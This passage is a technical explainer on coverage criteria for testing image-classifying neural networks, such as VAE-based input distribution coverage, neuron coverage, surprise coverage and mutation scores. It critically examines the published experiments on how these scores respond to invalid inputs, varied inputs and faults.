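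Feasibility matters when $t$ is close to $k$. A full combination of 63 intervals, all next to 0, lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, far inside the inner radius of about 5.3. Manifold combination coverage counts full combinations like this one, so it includes a great many that hardly any real image could reach.

A thin shell can also make combinations infeasible. To generate rare images, the test generator CIT4DNN (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) targets only the region between two densities. In the paper's example with two dimensions and four intervals per dimension, the outer part of the region between densities of 0.97 and 0.99 lies between radii of 2.90 and 3.26. The four central rectangles reach only 0.95 from the origin, so 4 of the 16 combinations are infeasible. Covering each interval of each dimension once takes four test descriptions for the whole region up to 0.99,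 but six for the outer part.

### Why 100% may be out of reach

The denominator is based on the assumption that latent vectors follow the prior, but IDC counts the encoder's means, which by Kalinin's result vary less than the prior. If the encoder's distributions have an average variance of 0.3, the means have a variance of 0.7. If the means are also normally distributed, each outermost interval receives about 2.5% of the images instead of 5%.

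The effect multiplies across dimensions. Under the prior, one image in 8,000 would fall into any given triple of outermost intervals. With a variance of 0.7, the figure is about one in 67,000, and with a variance of 0.5, it is one in a million. All of these triples are possible, but a tester who collects ordinary images will not fill them all.

At moderate scores, though, the loss is small. If 10,000 random tests had independent means with a variance of 0.7, they would cover about 68% of the 3-way combinations, compared with 71% under the prior. The full MNIST test set scored 59%, so shrinkage of this size would explain a fairly small part of the gap from 71%. The rest must come from other departures from the prior, such as dependence between dimensions or clusters with empty space between them.

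Some combinations cannot be reached at all, such as those that limit coverage with the Two-Stage VAE for Fashion-MNIST to about 91%. Generating images for the missing combinations doesn't necessarily help, because the encoder may map a generated image to a more typical point in the latent space than the one it was generated from.

A tester can estimate how serious the problem is by scoring the training images. If the latent vectors of MNIST's 60,000 training images followed the prior, they would cover 99.9% of the 3-way combinations at 20 intervals. If the training set scores far below that, the denominator includes many combinations that real images rarely or never reach, and the test set's score should be compared with the training set's score instead of 100%.

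### Choosing t and the number of intervals

Dola and colleagues chose their settings to keep the score from saturating, or getting so close to its maximum that further tests can't raise it. Pairwise coverage is the usual measure in combinatorial testing, but it saturated early in their preliminary runs, so they used 3-way coverage ($t=3$). They then tried between 5 and 25 intervals on the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and chose 20, which kept the score at or below 80% for every VAE and dataset.

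The next table shows why these settings work. It gives the expected coverage from 10,000 random tests whose latent vectors follow the prior. The values hold for any number of dimensions.

| $t$ | Intervals | Combinations per choice of dimensions | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 4,096 | 91% |
| 3 | 20 | 8,000 | 71% |
| 3 | 24 | 13,824 | 51% |
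| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 | 6% |

The expected score depends almost entirely on the ratio of the number of tests to $m^t$. With 20 intervals, a test set of 1,000 images can't score above 12.5% at $t=3$, however varied it is, but its expected score at $t=2$ is 92%. Someone with a small test set should therefore use a lower $t$ or fewer intervals.

Avoiding saturation is a sensible aim for an experiment, but it makes comparisons with other criteria hard to interpret. Dola and colleagues wanted room for the score to rise because they planned to add generated tests and see which criterion rose most. They took the other criteria's settings as fixed, including a threshold of 0.25 for neuron coverage, and didn't tune them to leave the same room. At IDC's settings, 1,000 more random tests would be expected to raise the score from 71% to 75% if they followed the prior, so a rise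 of a few points isn't a sign that the new images are unusual.

**The case for a higher $t$.** According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the field, real systems typically have interactions well above the 2-way level. NIST's failure data show this less strongly, and none of this evidence concerns latent dimensions. Latent spaces provide a separate reason to go above 2. If the VAE encodes rotation as a ring in two dimensions, a failure that depends on rotation and stroke thickness involves three latent dimensions, and pairwise coverage could reach 100% without testing the combination that triggers it.

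In the CIT4DNN experiments, Dola and colleagues generated handwritten digits that covered every $t$-way combination of 20 intervals, for $t=1$, 2 and 3, then measured their variety with features that people had named, such as slant and brightness. Variety rose with $t$, and also when they went from 4 to 20 intervals at $t=3$. They concluded that raising $t$ helps more than adding intervals.

However, they didn't hold the number of images constant. Full coverage needs at least 20 images at $t=1$ and at least 8,000 at $t=3$, a 400-fold increase. Going from 4 to 20 intervals at $t=3$ raises the minimum from 64 to 8,000, only a 125-fold increase. More images fill more of a feature map regardless of $t$, so the experiment can't separate the effect of $t$ from the effect of the number of images.

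The number of images needed also limits $t$. In the same experiments, full 2-way coverage took between 528 and 832 generated images, depending on the dataset. Full 3-way coverage took between about 13,500 and 29,700, or about 100,000 with random draws from the prior. At $t=4$, the minimum would be 160,000.

**The case for fewer intervals.** An interval shouldn't be much narrower than the VAE's uncertainty about where an image belongs. If the encoder's standard deviation in some dimension is 0.55 (a variance of 0.3), the range within one standard deviation of a mean of 0 extends over ten of the 20 intervals. Two images whose encoded distributions largely overlap may then count as different features, and a slight change to an image can cover a new combination.

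A tester can check this from the average KL divergence of each dimension, which is already available from the search for noise dimensions. In Kalinin's idealised VAE, if the standard deviation is the same for every image, it equals $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. In the dSprites VAE, the average KL divergence is about 4.24 for horizontal position and 2.07 for shape, which gives standard deviations of about 0.014 and 0.13. Twenty intervals are easily coarse enough for position and about as fine as the VAE can support for shape. A dimension with a KL divergence of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.55, so four or six intervals would be better. IDC as published uses the same number for every dimension, so the tester has to choose between losing detail in dimensions with small standard deviations and counting noise in those with large ones.

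Equal-probability intervals also divide the centre of each dimension finely and the tails hardly at all. Latent values of 0.05 and 0.20 fall into different intervals, while 1.7 and 4 fall into the same one. A tester who cares about extreme cases, such as very thick or very slanted digits, would want the opposite. IDC accepts any intervals that are symmetric around 0, so a tester could merge some of the central ones and add a boundary at 2.5 on each side. Fewer ordinary images would then reach the outermost combinations, but the score would at least reflect whether the tests include any images that do.

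## Checking how the score responds to invalid and to varied inputs

A coverage score should not change when a tester adds invalid inputs. A score that never changes would pass this check, so the tester also needs to check that adding new kinds of valid inputs raises the score.

The checks only make sense if the score can't fall as the test set grows and doesn't depend on the order of the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC meets neither condition. Its formula can give a lower score when tests are added, and Yuan and colleagues prevent this by keeping the old score, which makes the order matter. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, and 5 and −5 on two others. If the tests with smaller outputs come first, the program uses all four and reports a variance of 62.5. If they come last, it keeps the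 earlier score of 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. Order doesn't affect IDC, because it counts each combination once, whichever test reaches it first.

### Invalid inputs and the neuron coverage family

The main evidence on invalid inputs comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, which compares three test generators. DeepXplore changes an image until several networks disagree about it, while also trying to activate new neurons. It can change the lighting, cover part of the image, or add small black patches. DLFuzz makes slight changes that fool a single network and raise neuron coverage. DeepConcolic starts from one image and searches for up to 12 hours for inputs that activate particular neurons.

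Dola, Dwyer and Soffa ran these generators on four classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and four of house numbers (SVHN), with 500 starting images each for DeepXplore and DLFuzz. They used a VAE-based filter to identify invalid tests, although such a filter detects out-of-distribution inputs rather than invalid ones. It rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely. For DeepXplore on digits, the filter rejected over 90% of the images with a covered patch and under 1% of those with small black patches. It rejected 9% to 20% of DLFuzz's house-number tests and all of DeepConcolic's tests.

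They then measured coverage from the accepted tests, the rejected tests, and both together. The table shows their results for each dataset as percentages, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Generator | Criterion | Digits, accepted tests | Digits, all tests | House numbers, accepted tests | House numbers, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Neuron coverage | 60.4 | 70.8 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
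| DeepXplore | 100-multisection neuron coverage | 12.4 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| DeepXplore | Neuron boundary coverage | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepXplore | Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| DLFuzz | Neuron coverage | 67.8 | 67.8 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| DLFuzz | 100-multisection neuron coverage | 48.1 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 55.7 |
| DLFuzz | Neuron boundary coverage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
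| DLFuzz | Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Multisection coverage fails the first check, because the rejected tests raised it for every classifier with DeepXplore and for seven of the eight with DLFuzz. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage stay low, but rejected tests account for nearly all of both with DeepXplore on digits.

Neuron coverage looks much better on house numbers because it hardly responds to any inputs, including invalid ones. Three of the four classifiers scored between 44% and 46% on every set of tests, accepted or rejected, from all three generators. A score that changes this little would fail the second check.

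The paper's summary makes the problem look more general than it is. It reports that rejected tests matched or beat accepted ones in 72% of the comparisons and raised total coverage by more than 10 points in 25%. But 32 of the 96 comparisons (eight classifiers, three generators and four criteria) involve DeepConcolic, which produced no accepted tests to compare with. Of the 24 large rises, 15 come from DeepConcolic and so start from zero. The other nine come from DeepXplore, eight of them in multisection coverage.

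The numbers of accepted and rejected tests also differ. DeepXplore produced few accepted digits for some classifiers, so adding the rejected tests made the test set many times larger, and coverage under almost any criterion rises with more tests. A fairer comparison uses the first 100 accepted and the first 100 rejected tests for LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons. With DLFuzz, the accepted tests covered 24 neurons, and adding the rejected ones covered no more. With DeepXplore, the accepted tests covered 36 neurons and both sets together covered 42. (All the tests in DeepXplore's full run on the same network covered only 29 neurons, so the settings were probably different.) Even in this comparison, nobody measured how many more neurons another 100 accepted tests would have covered.

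This influences the size of the effect but not whether it exists. A criterion that ignored invalid inputs would show no rise, however many the tester added.

### Where IDC's resistance comes from

IDC passes the first check by construction, at least for the inputs its filter catches. A rejected image never reaches the counting step, so it can't add a combination, and the denominator doesn't depend on the tests.

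Without the out-of-distribution detector, an image of static could cover as many combinations as a real digit, so the score's resistance to invalid inputs comes from the detector. A tester could use the same detector to filter inputs before measuring neuron coverage.

In 2021, Dola and colleagues added the VAE's estimate of an image's probability to DeepXplore's objective and updated neuron coverage only when the filter accepted a test. From 200 starting images, the modified generator produced 191 accepted tests across the four digit classifiers, while the original produced 36. Neuron coverage from accepted tests was at least as high as with the original DeepXplore for all eight classifiers. The average time to produce an accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

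Dola and colleagues say that IDC avoids inflated scores from unrealistic inputs, but none of their experiments adds invalid images to a test set and compares IDC with and without its filter. Dola's thesis doesn't list such an experiment either. A brief search found no later study that adds the same invalid inputs to a test set and compares how the scores of several criteria change. The closest is Yuan and colleagues' control experiment with harmless perturbations, but it altered the images only slightly. Guo and colleagues say the field still needs standardized evaluation.

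The missing experiment isn't hard to design. A tester would start from one set of ordinary images and make three separate additions of equal size:

1. Images that are certainly invalid, from a source that played no part in setting the filter's threshold.
2. More ordinary images, to measure how far the score rises with size alone.
3. Valid images of a kind that the set lacks.

The tester would then compute each criterion on each enlarged set, with and without the filter. If filtered neuron coverage did as well as IDC, the learned features would give no advantage on these two checks.

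### How much a leaky filter lets in

Any filter will accept some invalid inputs. Suppose a tester adds 10,000 invalid images to a set of digits and the filter wrongly accepts 500 of them. This 5% error rate is realistic, since the 2021 filters misjudged up to 6% or 11% of the images in one of the datasets used to set their thresholds. With six useful latent dimensions, 20 intervals and $t=3$, there are 160,000 combinations and each image covers 20. The 500 images can cover at most $500\times20=10{,}000$ combinations, or 6.25% of the total, so they can raise the score by at most 6.25 percentage points.

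One test covers $1/m^t$ of the combinations, where $m$ is the number of intervals, whatever the number of dimensions. $L$ leaked images can therefore raise the score by at most $L/m^t$, and they raise it by that much only if every combination they cover is covered by no other image. MNIST's test images already cover 59% of the combinations under this VAE. If the leaked images' latent vectors followed the prior and the uncovered combinations were spread evenly, the expected rise would be about 2.5 percentage points.

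The same kind of bound exists for other criteria:

| Criterion | Most that one test can add, in points | Most that 500 tests can add, in points |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, $t=3$, 20 intervals | 0.0125 | 6.25 |
| IDC, $t=3$, 10 intervals | 0.1 | 50 |
| Surprise coverage, 1,000 buckets | 0.1 | 50 |
| 100-multisection neuron coverage | 1 | 100 |
| Neuron coverage | 100 | 100 |

So IDC has some protection that a filter alone wouldn't give to neuron coverage. It comes from dividing the domain finely, not from the learned features, and it weakens quickly with coarser settings. It also limits good tests equally. At 20 intervals, 500 excellent new images can add at most 6.25 points, so the effect of a leak of this size could easily be as large as the rise a tester is looking for.

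A 5% leak is also optimistic for invalid images that resemble the training data. Likelihood regret had an AUROC of 0.714 for distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of the real photographs would accept about 80% of the faces. With 10,000 faces, the bound would be 100 points. Anyone who runs the first check should therefore report both the change in the score and how many of the invalid images the filter accepted.

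### New tests that pass the filter

For the second check, Dola and colleagues compared IDC with six criteria based on neuron activations. They started with the test images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added generated tests in successive batches of 1,000. The first batch came from DeepXplore. The next seven came from DeepTest, which shifts, resizes, shears or rotates images or changes their contrast, brightness or sharpness. The last came from DLFuzz. Dola and colleagues left out brightened images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because the filter rejected most of them, which left 25 cases.

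They treated a rise of 1% as the smallest that isn't trivial. IDC rose by less than that in five of the 25 cases, distance-based surprise coverage in eight, and strong neuron activation coverage in 19. They also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired measurements by size, to check whether IDC rose more than each alternative:

| Alternative | p-value | Did IDC rise significantly more? |
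|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.00000003 | Yes |
| 100-multisection neuron coverage | 0.00000015 | Yes |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.005 | Yes |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.018 | Yes |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.070 | No |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.552 | No |

The first p-value is $1/2^{25}$, the smallest that a one-sided test on 25 pairs can give, so IDC rose more than neuron coverage in every case. The result for strong activation coverage looks odd given its 19 trivial rises. It probably rose a lot in the few cases where it rose at all, as with changed contrast on Fashion-MNIST, and the test gives large differences more weight. Distance-based surprise coverage rose more than IDC for seven of the nine batches on CIFAR-10, the most complicated of the three datasets.

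Dola and colleagues used a detector to filter the generated tests before computing any of the criteria, including neuron coverage and IDC. The experiment therefore only compares how much each score rises for new inputs that the detector accepted. It doesn't measure how much invalid inputs would raise the scores.

A larger rise in IDC isn't necessarily better either, because ordinary images also raise it at these settings. If latent vectors followed the prior, even a ninth batch of ordinary images would add 1.2 points, so IDC would be expected to pass the 1% line every time with images that contained nothing new. The comparison needs a control batch of ordinary images or near-copies to show how much of each rise comes from variety.

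The 25 cases also aren't independent, since each batch is added to a set that already contains the earlier ones. But Dola and colleagues chose their VAEs conservatively, using the ones that had given the lowest scores in their earlier comparison. They say that any of the others would have given larger rises.

### Variety that the experimenter controls

We can tell how much variety a batch of dSprites images contains because the dataset's five features are known. It has 737,280 images, one for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Dola and colleagues used a tenth of them as test images and trained three kinds of VAE, ten times each. They measured 3-way coverage with ten intervals per dimension, so five useful dimensions gave 10,000 combinations.

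The experiment started with a set of images that had only some of the values of one feature, such as the two smallest sizes. The set was then enlarged either by adding test images with the next value, such as the third size, or by adding all the training images with the values already in the set. The second way added at least nine times as many images as the first, but no new values.

With images of two sizes, the median score under a five-dimensional β-TCVAE was 60.64%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.93%, while adding about 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.16%.

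A rough calculation, which assumes that one latent dimension tracks size and that the images fill every interval they can, gives almost the same numbers. Six of the ten triples of dimensions include the size dimension. Images in two of the six sizes would cover a third of each of those triples and all of the other four, for a total of 60%. Three sizes would cover 70%. On this dataset, at least, the score seems to measure what it should.

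Across all features and VAEs, the smaller but more varied addition raised the score more in 585 of 750 comparisons, or 78%. The p-values were below 0.00000001 for shape, size and both positions, but 0.99 for rotation. If the test was one-sided, as the hypothesis suggests, the result for rotation means that the larger addition usually raised the score more.

The likely cause is the symmetry of the shapes. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn. Each of the 40 rotation values spans 9 degrees, so there are no new squares after ten values and no new ellipses after 20. From then on, only hearts look different, and two thirds of the added images repeat old ones, so IDC should not rise much for them. Dola and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. Repeating the experiment with hearts alone would test it.

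The experiment also doesn't establish Dola and colleagues' conclusion that IDC measures how features interact. Each addition brought in a new value of a single feature, together with every value of the others, so a score that only counted single values would pass too. To test interactions directly, one could start with images in which, for example, every shape and every position appears but hearts are always on the left, then add hearts on the right and check whether the score rises.

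A more basic objection to experiments of this kind is that coverage and diversity aren't the same thing. Kim and colleagues raise it against Yuan and colleagues, who ranked test sets by diversity and treated that ranking as the correct order for coverage. A less varied test set might concentrate on borderline cases where the network is weak. The objection has less force against the dSprites experiment, because IDC is presented as a measure of feature variety and the experiment is a fair test of whether it is one. Whether testers should want that variety still depends on whether varied tests find more faults.

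### Comparison with mutation scores

Mutation testing instead uses many deliberately damaged copies of the network. The mutation score is the share of these copies that the test set distinguishes from the original. DeepCrime, the tool that Dola and colleagues used, makes the copies by retraining the network with the kinds of mistakes developers make, such as faults in the training data or settings. In its own experiments, DeepCrime needed an average of 2,680 trained models per dataset, so Dola and colleagues left out CIFAR-10.

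They split the MNIST test images into left-leaning and right-leaning digits, and separated clothing from footwear and bags in the Fashion-MNIST test images. A score that reflects variety should be lower for each part than for the whole. The last column estimates the lowest IDC score that a random selection of the same size would be expected to get, assuming the two groups of digits are equally large. This estimate isn't from their paper.

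| Test images | Mutation score | IDC | IDC for a random selection, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits leaning left | 100% | 36.3% | 36% |
| Digits leaning right | 93.3% | 32.8% | 36% |
| All digits | 100% | 59.3% | |
| Footwear and bags | 91.9% | 25.2% | 29% |
| Clothing | 80.6% | 36.7% | 40% |
| All fashion images | 100% | 57.0% | |

Dola and colleagues report that the mutation score fell by an average of 3.3% for the parts of MNIST and 13.7% for the parts of Fashion-MNIST, while IDC fell by 41.7% and 45.7%. They conclude that mutation testing is much less sensitive than IDC to the variety of features.

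But the parts are also smaller than the whole, and IDC falls when a test set shrinks, even if its variety doesn't change. The full set of digits misses 40.7% of the combinations. If all combinations were equally likely, a random half would miss $\sqrt{0.407}$, or 64%, and so cover 36%. Some combinations are likelier than others, so a random half would cover more than 36%, by an unknown amount. Size alone could therefore account for as much as 23 of the 25 points that IDC lost on average when the digits were split. The fashion images give slightly stronger evidence, since both parts scored at least 3 points below a random selection of the same size. IDC does seem to respond to the missing features, but much less than the reported figures suggest.

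The two measures also rank the fashion images in opposite orders. Footwear and bags have the higher mutation score and clothing has the higher IDC, partly because there are 6,000 images of clothing and 4,000 of footwear and bags.

The digits that lean left got a mutation score of 100% because they were enough to expose every damaged copy. This isn't necessarily a failure of mutation testing, since none of DeepCrime's mistakes has much to do with which way a digit leans. Dola and colleagues expected this result, because nobody designed the existing kinds of damage with features in mind. They suggest removing the training images that contain a certain combination of latent intervals and retraining the network, but they didn't run this experiment. Only tests that contain the missing combination would be likely to expose the damage. That would be a much better comparison, because it would show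 whether a gap in the IDC score corresponds to a fault that the test set doesn't expose.

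## Checking whether the score predicts faults

Researchers check whether a coverage score predicts faults by scoring many test sets, counting the faults each one exposes, and calculating the correlation between the two. Counting faults takes some care. Differences in test set size alone can produce a near-perfect correlation.

### Counting faults instead of mispredictions

A neural network has no faulty line to which a programmer could trace a misprediction, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate faults by clustering the mispredictions:

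1. Run the network on its training and test images and keep every image it gets wrong.
2. Describe each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, the pretrained network they also use for geometric diversity. Add the true class and the class that the network chose.
3. Compress the 514 numbers into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and treats isolated points as noise.

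Each cluster then counts as one fault. If the clusters are $C_1,\dots,C_k$, the fault detection rate of a test set $T$ is

$$\mathrm{FDR}(T)=\frac{|\{i:\ T\cap C_i\neq\varnothing\}|}{k}$$

Suppose a digit classifier's mispredictions fall into five clusters, one of which contains fours read as nines. A test set with 40 of those fours and no other mispredictions has a rate of 20%, while one with only four mispredictions, each from a different cluster, has a rate of 80%.

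Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested their clusters of images that the original network had misclassified. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. Accuracy on the held-back images averaged 67% for a 12-layer network and 69% for ResNet20, both on CIFAR-10. The retrained 12-layer network also got 28% of the images in other clusters right. So images in one cluster seem to be misclassified for a shared reason, although the clusters aren't fully separate. Some of the 28% may come from retraining itself, since a retrained network makes slightly different mistakes. Retraining without any of the clustered images would show how much.

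The method misses rare faults, because HDBSCAN needs several similar images to form a cluster and the procedure deletes the rest. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider this acceptable, since frequent faults matter more. Missing rare faults is a bigger problem when judging a score like IDC, which gives extra credit for rare combinations of features. If a test set contains the only barred seven that the network misclassifies, that image raises the coverage score but not the fault count.

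### Pushing neuron coverage up

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised neuron coverage and measured how the tests changed. They started with 100 images, spread equally over the classes, and altered them with one of two standard adversarial attacks. An extra term in the attack's objective rewarded more even activity across a layer's neurons. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying this term's weight from 0 to 100,000, along with the network, the attack and its settings. Every set has 100 images, so size can't explain any differences between them.

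For each test set, they measured "defect detection", naturalness and output balance as well as neuron coverage. "Defect detection" was the share of images on which the attack succeeded. They measured naturalness with two scores used to judge image generators, one of which was the Fréchet inception distance. Output balance was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. Each measure gave 64 results, and they counted a positive correlation with neuron coverage as strong if it was at least 0.7.

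| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with neuron coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations between coverage and defect detection come from one digit classifier under one attack. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute the loss of balance across classes to some classes activating more neurons than others, so an attack that seeks higher coverage pushes images towards those classes.

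The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. Part of this drop comes from the design, because an attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to fool the network. Any second goal would probably have the same effect. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, and Harel-Canada and colleagues limit their warning to that use. It is weaker evidence about scoring an existing test set. It also counts successful attacks as defects, not the mistakes a network makes on ordinary images. This matters because Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated with mispredictions when the test sets contained adversarial images, but not when they contained only natural ones.

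### Natural test sets of equal size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural images. For each of six combinations of network and dataset, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). For each combination and size, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and the number of faults, which gives 30 correlations per measure. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it equals 1 when both quantities put the test sets in the same order.

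| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the VGG-16 features | 10 |
| 1,000-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-3 neuron coverage (neurons that are among the three most active in their layer for some test) | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
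| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Of the 210 correlations between the seven coverage criteria and faults, 18 are significant and positive. If none of the criteria were related to faults, a two-sided test at the 5% level would still produce about five by chance. So there may be a weak relationship in some cases, but a tester couldn't rely on it.

The result for geometric diversity is consistent, but with 60 test sets, even a weak Spearman correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected only a moderate correlation, because their clusters only approximate faults. In preliminary experiments that used mispredictions instead of clusters, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the mispredictions, so the case for geometric diversity depends on the clustering.

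Geometric diversity and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features, so a test set whose images are far apart in that space may reach more clusters whether or not those clusters are real faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested a related concern by clustering the whole test set, including the images the network got right. They found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters a sample covered and the number of faults it exposed. That is reassuring, but repeating the fault clustering with features from another network would test the first concern directly.

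The poor results for coverage may also be due to the use of random test sets. Random test sets of the same size are much alike, so their coverage scores differ little, and noise could hide a real effect. A test set built to have high coverage might still expose more faults than a random one.

The table omits both criteria that use a VAE's latent space. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out manifold combination coverage because published results showed no advantage over neuron-based criteria. The "IDC" they discuss is importance-driven coverage, an unrelated criterion that measures coverage of influential neurons, and they couldn't run its code.

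### IDC's own evidence and the effect of size

Dola and colleagues report a positive correlation between IDC and the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set. They count individual mispredictions, without clustering them into faults. How well the correlation supports IDC as a predictor of faults depends on how the test sets differ in size.

In an invented example, a tester has 5,000 images in five batches of 1,000. The tester scores the first batch, then the first two together, and so on, so each test set contains the one before it. The last column counts the images whose file number is even.

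| Images so far | Mispredictions | IDC | Neuron coverage | Even file numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41 | 11.8% | 61.0% | 493 |
| 2,000 | 79 | 22.1% | 61.9% | 1,004 |
| 3,000 | 124 | 31.3% | 62.2% | 1,511 |
| 4,000 | 158 | 39.3% | 62.4% | 1,996 |
| 5,000 | 205 | 46.4% | 62.5% | 2,502 |

IDC, neuron coverage and the count of even file numbers each have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 with mispredictions, although neuron coverage barely changes. None of these values, including mispredictions, can fall when the tester adds images, so they all rank the five test sets in the same order.

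Only ties can lower the correlation. If neuron coverage had stopped rising at 62.2%, its last three values would be equal and its correlation would be 0.89. With ten nested test sets and one tied pair, the correlation would be 0.997. One should therefore expect correlations between 0.99 and 1 from nested test sets, whatever the score measures.

Now take the same five batches separately, so that every test set has 1,000 images:

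| Batch | Mispredictions | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 38 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 45 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 34 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 47 | 11.5% |

The correlation is now −0.7. These numbers are made up, and five batches are far too few to draw conclusions from, but they show that a score can correlate perfectly with faults across nested sets and negatively across sets of equal size. Dola and colleagues used nested sets when they compared VAEs. On sets built that way, IDC and nearly every other criterion in the neuron coverage family would have a correlation close to 1 with mispredictions. To learn whether IDC measures something relevant to faults, one has to compare test sets of the same size.

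### TEASMA's predictions

*TEASMA* is a procedure for converting a coverage score into a predicted fault detection rate, so that a tester can judge a test set before paying anyone to label it. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the network's faults by clustering its mispredictions on the training set. Draw random subsets of the training set, 300 at each size, and keep adding smaller and larger sizes until the subsets' fault detection rates run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Calculate the coverage score of every subset.
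2. Fit several regression models that predict the fault detection rate from the score, and keep the one that fits best.
3. Calculate the score of a new, unlabelled test set and use the model to predict its fault detection rate, with a 95% prediction interval.

The procedure works with any score. It has been tried with IDC, distance-based and likelihood-based surprise coverage, and a mutation score on eight combinations of network and dataset, from a small digit classifier to an ImageNet network. The mutation score came from altering the trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights or swapping neurons, so it needed no retraining, unlike DeepCrime's method. In a trial on MNIST, this approach took 49 minutes, while DeepCrime took over 123 hours.

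On the training subsets in *TEASMA*, IDC and both kinds of surprise coverage had Spearman correlations of 0.99 or 1 with the fault detection rate in all eight cases. In the experiment with natural test sets of equal size, the two surprise coverages together had three significant positive correlations out of 60. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the *TEASMA* subsets vary widely in size, as its procedure requires.

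The mutation scores support this explanation. The developers calculated three of them from the same damaged copies:

| Mutation score | What it measures | Spearman correlation with fault detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| By class | Share of pairs of damaged copy and class that at least one test exposes | 0.98–1 |
| By copy | Share of damaged copies that at least one test exposes | 0.45–0.92 |
| Average per test | Average share of copies that a single test exposes | Below 0.1 |

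The score by class is a total that keeps growing as the subsets get larger. The score by copy is also a total, but a fairly small subset can expose most copies, so larger subsets add little to it. The average doesn't grow with subset size, and its correlation almost disappears.

A rough calculation compares IDC with the chance that random images reveal a given fault. LeNet-5, the digit classifier in the experiments, classifies 96% of the 60,000 training images correctly and mispredicts about 2,400. The procedure found 307 faults, or roughly eight mispredicted images per fault. If all the faults were the same size, the chance that $n$ random images include at least one of a given fault's eight images would be $1-(1-8/60000)^n = 1-(1-1/7500)^n$. For random images whose latent vectors follow the prior, IDC with $t=3$ and 20 intervals is $1-(1-1/8000)^n$.

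| Random images | Expected fault detection rate | Expected IDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 93% | 92% |

The two columns nearly agree, even though the calculation assumes no connection between latent combinations and faults. They are close only because faults of eight images happen to be about as rare as one combination in 8,000. This coincidence probably explains why the best regression model for IDC on this network is a straight line, while for some of the other networks it is a curve or a set of steps.

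**Predictions on test sets.** The developers then drew subsets of the ordinary test sets and compared the predicted fault detection rates with the actual ones. The table gives the results over the eight cases. The slope is that of the best-fitting line through the origin, so a slope of 1.5 means the actual rate was typically about 1.5 times the predicted one. The average error is the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

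| Score | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score by class | 0.95–1.23 | 0.09 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.81–1.67 | 0.17 |
| IDC | 1.10–1.62 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 1.48–8.32 | Not calculated |

An average error of 0.18 is large for a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. A tester who sees a predicted rate of 60% would have to allow for an actual rate of roughly 40% or 80%. IDC's error ranged from 0.06 for a classifier of house numbers to 0.25 for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did so badly that the developers dropped it from the final comparison. With its slope of 8, a predicted rate of 10% corresponds to an actual rate of about 80%. Its correlation was still 0.99 or more on every training set, so a high correlation does not show that the predicted rates are accurate.

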